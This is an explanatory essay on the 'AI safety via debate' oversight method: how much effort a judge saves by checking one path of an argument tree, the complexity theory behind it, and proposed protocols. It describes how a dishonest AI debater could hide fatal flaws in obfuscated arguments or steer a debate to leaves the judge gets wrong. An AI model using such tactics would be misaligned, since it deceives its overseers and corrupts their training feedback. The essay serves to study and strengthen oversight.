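# Does checking one path of a debate save the judge exponential effort?

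## Debate trees, paths and the judge's job

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides which one has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when the people giving it have limited skill and time.

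Developers train AI systems partly on human verdicts about their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and someone who could never program a simulated robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one. Irving and his co-authors were worried about tasks where a person can neither produce an answer nor see what is wrong with the AI's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many choices with several plausible options, and on unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge all of that directly from the final output.

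Some evidence suggests that humans now have little advantage over AI models as judges. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items that resemble oversight work, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both humans and models make mistakes, so the figures do not describe oversight in general. But on those tasks, a developer who graded the model against the committees' verdicts would have been using a standard slightly less accurate than the model itself.

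Debate rests on the hope that a judge can assess an argument between two experts more easily than the subject itself. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, compares the judge to a jury that listens to expert witnesses.

### The rules of the game

The 2018 game has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
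3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge sees the question, the answers and all the statements, and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Neither debater has an assigned side or instructions to lie.

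In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) define the zero-sum incentive with two losses. One debater proposes an answer and the other tries to refute it. The proposer's loss goes up by one whenever the judge's verdict differs from the proposed answer, and the opponent's loss goes up by one whenever the verdict agrees with it. Over T debates the two losses add up to exactly T, so one debater's loss can be lower only if the other's is higher. This gives each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which the judge relies on, because debaters who shared the reward could agree on a false answer.

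Whether the incentive favours truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question and say the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Developers would look for such an equilibrium through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs do. After training, they can stop after the second rule and take the answer, so the judge works mainly during training.

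In the AI game, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. The judge's saving depends on this rule, which differs from human debating contests, where speakers lose credit for leaving some of the opponent's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues say that short debates need the rule to be powerful, because it lets the debaters compress a large body of argument into a single line of the most contentious points. They allow that human judges may find the rule unintuitive and would then need explicit instruction, because a judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still want to reward the moving one.

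### A holiday in Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, so Alaska now looks like the right answer. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again.

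Because the judge's opinion has changed with every statement, the debaters decide when the debate ends. A debater resigns when they no longer believe that another statement could change the judge's mind. Debaters also may not switch to a new answer partway through. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "no, Hawaii", she should have lost, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Hawaii may be the best destination, but then Alice should have opened with it, and the loss pushes training toward opening with the best answer.

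*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) shows more of what Alice and Bob could have said in this debate. The version below is based on the paper's, with the arguments they actually made in bold.

- **Alaska is the best place to go.**
  - **Bali is better.**
    - **Your passport will not arrive in time.**
      - **Expedited service takes only two weeks.**
    - Bali is too hot.
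      - You prefer too hot to too cold.
        - Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer.
          - It is January.
    - You hate jet lag.
      - Medication can help.
      - The trip is long enough for you to adjust.
    - The flight takes longer.
      - The difference is insignificant next to the length of the trip.
  - Ohio is better.

This is an argument tree. The claim at the top, that Alaska is the best place to go, is the root claim, which the debate has to settle. A claim with nothing beneath it is a leaf claim, and should be simple enough for the judge to decide directly. A path is a chain of claims from the root claim down to one leaf claim. A leaf's ancestor claims are the claims above it on its path. For the claim about expedited service, these are the passport problem, the case for Bali and the case for Alaska.

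The size of a tree depends on its branching factor, b, which is the number of claims directly under each claim, and its depth, d, which is the number of levels below the root. Theorists usually assume a regular tree, which has b^d leaves. The holiday tree is small and irregular, with four claims under Bali and one under the passport problem, and its longest path goes down five levels. It contains fourteen claims, six of them leaves, and the debate about the passport covered four claims and one leaf.

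Each claim in the holiday tree is an objection to the one above it, whereas much of the later theory uses trees of supporting subclaims. The two are compatible because raising an objection amounts to choosing a subclaim to dispute. "Alaska is the best place to go" rests on the subclaims that Bali is not better, that Ohio is not better, and so on for every other destination, and Bob disputes the first of these when he says "Bali". Li and colleagues describe their game in terms of supporting subclaims. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one, and they repeat the step on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

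A leaf claim seldom makes sense alone. To see that "expedited service takes only two weeks" settles anything, the judge has to know that the dispute is about a passport, that Bali requires one, and that the departure is more than two weeks away. Context here means everything beyond a leaf claim's wording that the judge needs to understand it: definitions, ancestor claims, source material and background concepts. The source material can be very large. Irving and colleagues imagine a question about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, and an answer that is a hundred-page report on monetary policy. In such cases the debaters reveal small parts of the material as they go, which works only if they cannot falsify those parts. How much context a judge can do without is a separate, harder question.

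### The claim about one path

Irving and colleagues grant that the reason for the correct answer is the entire tree, with every point and counterpoint, and nobody could show all of that to a human. They claim that "a single path chosen by strong agents provides evidence for the whole tree", and conclude from this that "debates can be short because they are unbranched". They think long arguments are usually long because they cover many separate lines. If an argument looks like one long sequence of steps, a debater can state the conclusion of the first half, and the two sides then choose which half to examine.

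The judge can infer something about the whole tree from one path because the debaters chose that path. Alice had at least four objections to Bali and picked the passport. If she is good at foreseeing which objections will survive a reply, then the passport was the most promising of the four, and its failure is a reason to think the others would have failed too. Irving and Askell play out one of the other objections. Alice says Bali is too hot, and the reply is that you prefer too hot to too cold. She then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, and the reply is that it is January. Alice loses this exchange too, arguably by more, which matches the verdict of the judge who heard only about passports.

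In Go, likewise, the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, and no spectator can examine them all. One game between two strong players is still evidence about how good the opening was, and a novice who can count the final score can tell who won.

The 2018 paper uses the word "evidence", and how strong that evidence is depends on how skilled the debaters are. Irving and Askell accept that answers will get worse if debaters are bad at predicting which lines will win, because they will overlook important arguments. Lechner and colleagues add that theorists have mostly analysed the game as if the debaters already played it well, although a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it.

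Researchers have repeated the claim many times since, but their versions differ in how much of the debate the judge reads. Under the 2018 rules, the judge sees every claim on the path. On a conference slide, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras likewise have the human verify one path down the tree. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the debaters follow a single branch and human judges decide only the final sub-problem. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the full tree is a computation that would take too many resources to run, with human judgments at its leaves, and debate is a way to skip steps. Reading a path and deciding its last claim are different amounts of work, so the size of the saving depends on which one is counted as the judge's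 job.

### Four units of effort

The simplest way to measure the judge's effort is to count the leaf claims judged. Li and colleagues use this kind of count. They treat human judgment as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions, and they try to ask it few of them. In the holiday debate, the judge had to judge one leaf claim.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count bits queried, the number of bits of the input and the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They justify this measure by saying that human time is typically one of the most expensive resources, but their proofs are about bits, and they deliberately leave the length of the transcript out of the definition. A debate can therefore do very well by this measure while the debaters write far more than anyone could read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "query"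 to mean a look at one bit, whereas Li and colleagues use it to mean a question put to human judgment.

Words read and minutes spent are closer to what a human judge would call effort. In experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues limited each debater's argument in a round to 250 characters and gave the judge at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They aimed for correct verdicts more than 90% of the time. Under their rules, the judge decides the final round but may have to read the earlier rounds to understand its claims. In the holiday debate, the four statements total nineteen words in the original, seven of them in the leaf claim. A judge who reads the whole path but decides only one leaf claim therefore avoids deciding many others, but saves proportionally less reading.

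The number of words in a debate also may not reflect how long it takes to judge. In an earlier phase, when the debates had little structure, Barnes and colleagues found that very smart and motivated judges could spend about an hour on a debate without judging reliably. Under the tight character limit that followed, debaters could not refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts, and the dishonest debater exploited the vagueness, which left the judge with more to work out even though there were fewer words to read.

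### Why the judge's time is scarce

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that developers depend on human judgments at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing the finished system. It lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Self-play makes this limit harder to manage because two AI systems can produce debates much faster than people can read them.

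Irving and colleagues propose to get around this with a reward predictor, a model that learns from a sample of human verdicts to predict how a human would judge, and then judges most debates. They expect the predictor to need less data than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can check how closely the predictor matches a human by showing both the same debate. Buhl and colleagues plan for more judging, because in their scheme training continues while the system is in use and any answer or action may be evaluated. They also allow simulated judges, provided that the verdicts reliably reward correct answers.

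A predictor reduces the number of debates that people must judge, but it doesn't make any one debate easier to judge. It also learns from the verdicts people gave, including those they reached in a hurry or without understanding the claim.

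## Counting what the judge reads: the whole tree against one path

A regular argument tree with a branching factor of 3 and a depth of 10 has 3^10 = 59,049 leaf claims. A debate about it lasts ten moves and ends at one leaf claim. If each leaf claim takes a minute to decide, a judge would need about 984 hours to decide them all. After a debate, the judge needs one minute for the leaf claim, plus the time to follow the ten moves.

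### From 59,049 leaves to 243 to one

Suppose each level of this tree is a move, as in the holiday debate, and Alice and Bob take turns. If Alice wants to prove, with no opponent present, that she would win, she needs to show the judge only part of the tree. On her own turns one good move is enough, but on Bob's turns she has to cover all three replies, because he could make any of them. The number of lines she must show therefore triples on each of Bob's five turns and stays the same on hers, which gives 3^5 = 243 leaf claims. In general she must show b^(d/2) leaf claims, the square root of the number in the full tree.

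If a judge decides all 243 leaf claims in Alice's favour, the judge has a complete proof and doesn't need Bob. Bob reduces the 243 claims to one by choosing the replies himself. This works because one of the two debaters can always force a win. Alice can force a win on her own turn if at least one of the three next positions is winning for her, and on Bob's turn only if all three are. Working back from the leaves with these rules shows who can force a win from the root, and if both debaters play perfectly, that debater wins at the single leaf they reach.

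One leaf is weaker evidence than 243, because which leaf the judge sees depends on how well Bob plays. Suppose Alice's plan fails on one of the 243 lines. If Bob plays perfectly, he steers the debate to that line and wins. If he picks replies at random, he reaches it in one debate out of 243 on average, and in the other 242 the judge wrongly sides with Alice. The judge is in much the same position if neither debater is skilled enough to find the flaw.

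With a branching factor of 3, the three counts grow like this:

| Depth | Leaf claims in the full tree | Leaf claims in a proof that one side wins | Moves in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 243 | 10 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 59,049 | 20 |

Going from depth 10 to depth 20 adds ten moves to the debate and makes the full tree 59,049 times larger. A tree with N = b^d leaf claims needs a debate of d = log_b N moves. "Exponential" here describes how fast the saving grows with depth, and the saving in a particular debate may be small. In the holiday debate, the judge had only five fewer leaf claims to decide.

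The count changes somewhat when the tree consists of supporting subclaims, all of which must be true. Alice then has no alternatives to leave out, so a proof without an opponent covers all 59,049 leaf claims. A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about what debate requires of its judge, states the assumption that there is some tree in which a human can verify every leaf claim, and can also verify that each higher claim follows if its subclaims are true. The human doesn't have to be able to find this tree, because the debaters do. But at each step along the path, the judge has to read all three subclaims to check that they are enough to establish the claim above them. Over ten levels, the judge reads 31 claims including the root, compared with 11 on the path alone and 88,573 in the whole tree.

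The number of claims the judge reads along one path grows with the branching factor. If each claim had a thousand subclaims, the judge would read 10,001 claims to reach one leaf. The debaters can reduce that number by grouping the subclaims and repeatedly choosing between two halves.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues use halving to settle how many prime numbers there are below a large number. For example, there are 82,025 primes below 2^20, which is 1,048,576. A judge can easily test whether one number is prime, but checking the total this way would take about a million tests.

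Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice states how many primes lie below the midpoint, 524,288. Suppose she gives the true figure, 43,390. The judge subtracts and finds that she must be claiming 38,636 primes in the upper half, where there are really 38,635.
2. Bob says that the count for the upper half is false.
3. Alice states a count for the lower part of that half, the judge subtracts again, and Bob picks whichever part is now false.
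4. After 20 rounds the range has shrunk to a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime, and the result decides the debate.

Alice can choose where to hide the extra prime, but she can't get rid of it, because two true counts would add up to the true total. If she always puts it in the upper half, she ends up claiming that 1,048,575 is prime, which the judge can see at once is false because the number ends in 5.

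If Alice gives the true total and true counts at every level below it, Bob has no winning choice. But Bob can win if she splits a correct total into two wrong halves, even though her original answer was right.

The judge hears 21 counts from Alice and 20 choices from Bob, does 20 subtractions and tests one number. Doubling the range to 2^21 adds one round. The debaters do far more work, because Bob needs a correct count of his own to know which half's count is false.

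### Turning a long chain into a shallow tree

Following one path saves the judge no effort when the argument doesn't branch. In a proof of 1,024 steps where each step depends only on the one before, the path is the entire argument.

Halving solves this too. Alice states what the argument has established by step 512, Bob picks a half to dispute, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, the dispute is down to one step. This turns the chain into a tree with a branching factor of 2, a depth of 10 and 1,024 leaf claims.

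Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, apply the idea to a computer program that runs for T steps. One debater gives the program's state halfway through the run. The other picks one half and asks for its middle state, then keeps halving this way. The judge checks that each state is valid and that the last two are one step apart. The number of states to check grows with log T, so the judge checks about 20 for a run of a million steps.

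The judge must be able to read those states. For a program, a state is the contents of its memory, which Irving and colleagues require to be a manageable size. For an argument in prose, it would be everything established so far that later steps rely on, which could be many pages. They also note that their protocol works only for deterministic simulations. A process that involves chance has no single correct midpoint for Bob to compare with Alice's.

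Even one path may be too long for the judge. Irving and colleagues consider a debate limited to 100 moves about a game that the losing player could drag out past that limit. Alice can answer that the game will take too long to resolve. They then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her answer was wrong. If he doesn't, she has shown that the result depends on paths deeper than the debate can reach, and the judge should reward her for admitting ignorance.

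### Why debate can decide PSPACE

Irving and colleagues generalise from these examples by replacing the human judge with a computer program. Their theorem uses three classes of problem from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with n, the length of the input.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows like a power of n, such as n² or n³, and not like 2^n. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, you only have to check 44,850 pairs.

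PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes below 2^n is an example. A computer can go through the numbers one by one, remembering only the current number and the count so far.

Each class corresponds to a way of using the judge. Call the judge H and the question q. A judge who answers alone can handle problems in P. If one AI supplies a supporting argument x and the judge checks it, they can handle NP, where the answer is yes if *there is* an x that makes H accept. Now let Bob reply with y. Alice is right if *there is* an x such that *for every* y, H still accepts. The phrases "there is" and "for every" are called quantifiers, and each further move adds another one, alternating between the two:

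∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Formulas like this with a fixed number of moves define the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with P and NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover all of PSPACE.

The link between debates and memory runs in both directions. A computer can work out who should win a debate by trying every line. This takes exponential time but little memory, because the computer stores only the current line and some partial results. In the other direction, a computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so it can run for up to about 2^n steps before repeating a state. Repeatedly halving the disputed part of such a run settles the dispute in about n rounds.

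The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The judge in the formula receives every move as input, so "polynomial time" already includes reading the whole path. But the theorem lets the designer pick a judge to suit the problem, which isn't possible with a human judge, and it places no limit on the debaters' computing power, which is limited in practice. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only".

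*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises a different problem, that the judge has to behave strangely by treating claims about huge computations as true until someone challenges them. This amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. In the prime debate, for example, the judge accepts that there are 43,390 primes below 524,288 because Bob didn't object. According to the essay, a judge who evaluated every claim on its merits could settle only problems in NP, because the judge would then be doing the heavy work of verifying the opening answer.

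This seems to describe accurately what the judge does. The zero-sum rule gives Bob a reason to object to any false count he can profitably attack, so his silence is some evidence. But it is evidence about the debaters. All the judge has learned about the primes below 524,288 is that neither debater chose to dispute their count.

### What the judge would otherwise have done

At a minute per leaf claim, reading the whole depth-20 tree in the table would take more than 6,600 years, so nobody was ever going to do it. Without a debate, the judge would have done something else, so the debate doesn't save them 6,600 years of work.

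Without a debate, the judge might have assessed the answer directly, which usually takes less effort than listening to one. Debate therefore takes more of the judge's time here, so its benefit has to come from better verdicts.

The judge might also have read an explanation from one AI adviser. For the Facebook question, an explanation could be the list of 300 names, and the judge could check all 44,850 pairs. If Bob points out two people on the list who aren't friends, the judge checks only that pair. This is a big saving, but it grows only with the square of the group's size. Bob helps more when Alice says that no such group exists. Nobody knows a short proof that would always establish this, so a lone adviser could only assert it. In a debate, Bob can win by naming a group, so if he has the skill to find one and doesn't, the judge can conclude that there is none.

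Checking a random sample of leaves is a stronger alternative to debate than reading the whole tree. If 1% of the leaf claims are false, a judge who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the tree has 59,049 leaves or three billion. In the prime example, testing 1,000 random numbers would typically give an estimate within about 9,000 of the true count. That is enough to reject a claim of 200,000 primes, but not Alice's claim of 82,026. Sampling also does badly when one false leaf claim out of 59,049 changes the answer, because 300 random checks would find it only about once in 200 attempts. Debate has an exponential advantage over sampling only when such rare errors matter.

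Finally, there may be a better algorithm than brute force. Irving and colleagues cite a 1987 method by Lagarias and Odlyzko that counts the primes below 2^n in roughly 2^(n/2) steps, the square root of the number brute force needs. Ignoring constant factors, that is about a thousand steps instead of a million for 2^20. For 2^100 it is about 10^15 steps, while the debate takes 100 rounds. The debate still saves exponential effort, but much less than a comparison with brute force suggests.

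The best known algorithm can also change. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be made true. Until October 2026, theorists widely believed that solving it took exponential time. OpenAI then published a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this algorithm also counts the solutions. Debaters could count them by halving the set of possible assignments each round, which takes one round per variable. The debate's advantage over the best known algorithm is still larger than any polynomial, but no longer fully exponential.

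In practice the comparison hasn't changed. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that would fit in a computer. The result also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, still take roughly 2^n steps.

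### Whether the judge could manage alone

A judge might also be able to answer the same questions alone, using an undiscovered method. If P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can decide everything that debate can. Ruling this out would require a proof that P ≠ PSPACE, which nobody has found as of early December 2026.

Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are equal, either. Since NP lies between them, P = PSPACE would imply P = NP, and on 3 December Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that the P versus NP question was still open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. P ≠ PSPACE is at least as likely, because it follows from P ≠ NP.

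In November 2026, AI-written proofs settled VP versus VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. But according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proofs provide no technique for separating traditional classes such as P and NP, and no one knows whether a computer can solve in polynomial time all counting problems of the kind Irving and colleagues had in mind.

Theorists have proved something far weaker than an exponential gap. *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that a machine can reproduce any computation of t steps using only about √t memory, ignoring a logarithmic factor. An entry in a list of open problems, *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, states the consequence that some problems that need only about n bits of memory take nearly n² steps to solve. A judge working alone on one of these would need nearly n² steps. But a halving debate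 about it could last about n rounds, with a state of about n bits in each, so a judge who read every state would also read about n² bits. Williams's result by itself doesn't show that this judge saves any effort.

Settling whether P equals PSPACE might still make little difference to a human judge. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow ever to use, and the same is true of P and PSPACE. The classes describe how effort grows as inputs get longer, but a person with one afternoon to check 59,049 leaf claims has to skip most of them either way.

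## When one path is not enough evidence for the tree

In the debate about primes, Bob exposed Alice's false total by following it down to a single number. Three things made this possible:

- Bob could tell which of Alice's subclaims was false.
- The judge could safely treat a claim as true if nobody challenged it.
- The judge decided the leaf claim correctly.

One path is enough evidence for the whole tree only if all these premises hold. They are easy to satisfy in arithmetic, but each can fail in less clear-cut subjects, and a judge who reads only one path may be unable to tell.

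### When nobody objects

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski objected that the judge has to accept claims about huge computations until someone challenges them. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that these claims are true at equilibrium, where both debaters play optimally. A perfect Bob attacks every false claim he could beat, so any claim he leaves unchallenged would have survived a challenge.

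Demski asked how a human could verify this, since optimal play is itself an enormous computation. He came to accept, as part of the answer, that a judge who has a debate system already at equilibrium can use it to check. But then the judge's trust is justified only once training has succeeded, and developers need the judge's verdicts to train the system. Early in training, Bob may be silent because he hasn't yet learned to spot the flaw.

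Despite this circularity, the premise can start out false and become true if Bob can learn to find the false claims he misses. He has a reason to learn, because he could have won each debate in which he missed one.

Demski also pointed out that Bob might refuse to enter Alice's tree. Suppose Alice argues that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into three smaller ones. Bob says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. He adds that Alice's argument must contain a mistake, though he can't say where. If the judge lets him, he can lead the debate down a tree of his own that never reaches a leaf. Shah prefers rules that make each side pursue the other's argument. If the debaters explore both arguments in parallel, the judge has to follow two paths, which doubles the work but is still very little compared with checking the whole tree.

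### When the judge gets the leaf wrong

A judge who decides 99% of leaf claims correctly still gets about 590 wrong in a tree with 59,049 of them. Suppose Alice's answer is right and rests on all of these claims. Bob chooses a subclaim at every level, so he can lead the debate to any leaf, and he needs only one that the judge gets wrong. If he knows where the judge errs, he can beat a true answer every time, unless Alice finds a different argument that avoids those errors. If the leaf were chosen at random instead, the judge would err only 1% of the time.

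Demski gives a deliberately absurd example of such a weakness. The judge has to decide whether to approve a travelling salesman's route, but doesn't check its length and approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful".

Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input among the assumptions that a debate-based safety case must defend. They require human verdicts to be reliable over the relevant distribution of questions. Here, those are the questions that trained debaters steer toward, so a developer who measured the judge's accuracy on typical leaf claims could badly overestimate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves it as an open problem whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some limited set of questions.

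### Flaws that neither debater can find

Researchers have had the most trouble with the premise that Bob can tell which subclaim is false. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on further debates between people in the OpenAI project. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long one whose flaw neither debater can find, even though both may know that the conclusion is false.

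Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice says it is prime. She claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X, and she chooses X so that both claims look equally plausible.

Bob can run a standard test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. He knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, about a thousand rounds of halving would lead him to a factor, and nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048.

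Bob's own argument is that the test is mathematically sound. Alice can give him the same reply he gave her: one of his steps must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Any step of Bob's argument that the judge checks will be correct, but a small enough step of Alice's will almost always be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number, so his opponent's failure to find a mistake in his argument is stronger evidence than his failure to find one in hers. They are more worried about arguments that look ordinary.

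Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim F, Alice takes some statement A whose truth neither debater knows. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together they imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, while the second is true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. Alice can defend each claim the same way, using a new unknown statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 leaf claims, exactly one of which is false. It is equally likely to be any of them, and she can build the whole tree without knowing which one it is.

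In practice, a debater picks subclaims that an honest opponent might also have used, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy worked for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In their examples, it was unclear at the early branch points which half of the tree contained the mistake.

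Honest arguments didn't look very different. Barnes and Christiano show two partial honest trees, each with around 30 nodes and less than half of the tree expanded. At the leaves, the debaters disagreed at most over whether something was about 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

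A long argument needs this much confidence because small doubts compound. If a conclusion depends on 60 independent claims that are each 99% likely, it has a 55% chance of being right. At 96% each, the chance is about 9%. A judge who can't tell 99% from 96% at the leaf therefore can't tell a fairly good argument from a bad one.

An expert may still sense that something is wrong. Someone who has solved many physics problems might feel from experience that an approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling is hard to defend step by step to someone without the same experience. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check.

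The evidence comes from people debating one kind of problem, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. An AI debater might find flaws that people miss. But the RSA example shows that skill alone won't always be enough, because the argument takes almost no work to build and refuting it may require a computation that neither debater can do.

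### Catching a flaw once in 10,000 debates

A tree with a branching factor of 10 and a depth of 4 has 10,000 leaf claims. Suppose all of them must be true, but Alice has hidden a false one. If Bob can recognise the false subclaim at each level, he reaches the false leaf in four choices and the judge decides one leaf claim.

If he can't, he may as well choose at random. He then has a one in ten chance of picking the right subclaim at each level, so he reaches the false leaf in one debate out of 10,000. In general, the probability is b^-d, or one divided by the number of leaf claims.

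A 95% chance of catching Alice would require about 30,000 debates. The judge would decide 30,000 leaf claims, three times as many as the tree contains, because random paths often end at leaves the judge has already seen. Reading the whole tree would be quicker, so debate saves no effort here.

Debate did better than random sampling because Bob knew where to look. If he doesn't know, following a random path is just random sampling.

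Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random choices would probably expose its flaws. This is true if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its claims are false. Later researchers have worked on both possibilities.

### Letting the debaters read everything

The debaters can search a tree that is too large for the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob checks every step and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw in a part she hasn't expanded yet. If Bob can judge individual steps correctly, he will find the flaw.

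"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater do a limited amount of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

They give the example of an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions of dollars over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right. Having experts read a whole contract each time they gave the system feedback would be far too expensive. With this protocol, a human could give feedback after reading only the few sentences that Bob disputes.

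As Li and colleagues point out, the protocol can reduce the number of questions a human must judge to one, but the running time is still of order b^d. For the tree with 10,000 leaf claims, the judge decides one and the debaters work through all 10,000. This preserves the judge's exponential saving but leaves the exponential work to the debaters. They can easily handle 10,000 claims, but with the same branching factor and a depth of 12, they would have to write and check a trillion.

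Debate was compared with PSPACE because the original hope was that debaters could explore trees too large for anyone to write out. Barnes and Christiano think that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use randomness. For problems in MA, somebody can write down the whole argument.

Bob also has to predict what a human would say about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can do this using what they learned in training, but concede that this may overestimate the debaters' power.

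The figure of one question also depends on human judgment always giving the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for judgments that vary. They illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of human raters would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say the study has such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

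How close it needs to be depends on a number K, which measures how much small changes in human judgment can affect the final answer. If the probability of each verdict changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kε. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so in an argument of T steps, the judge saves effort only if K is much smaller than √T, but K can be as large as T.

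Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires the judge to measure the raters' share to within one part in 600, which takes about 20 million judgments by the protocol's formula. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is too large for anyone to run the protocol with these settings. The proof is useful mainly for showing for which arguments the judge's work can stay constant.

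### Making Alice find Bob's mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short path without asking Bob to find the flaw. Their protocol, which first appeared in 2025, works like this:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with, and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
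4. They repeat these steps on that subclaim. At the bottom, the judge decides the leaf claim, and the last payment depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict.

Alice also receives a reward during the debate if Bob's estimates at one level are inconsistent with his estimates at the level above. The reward is proportional to his error, and she receives it only if she got the direction of the error right.

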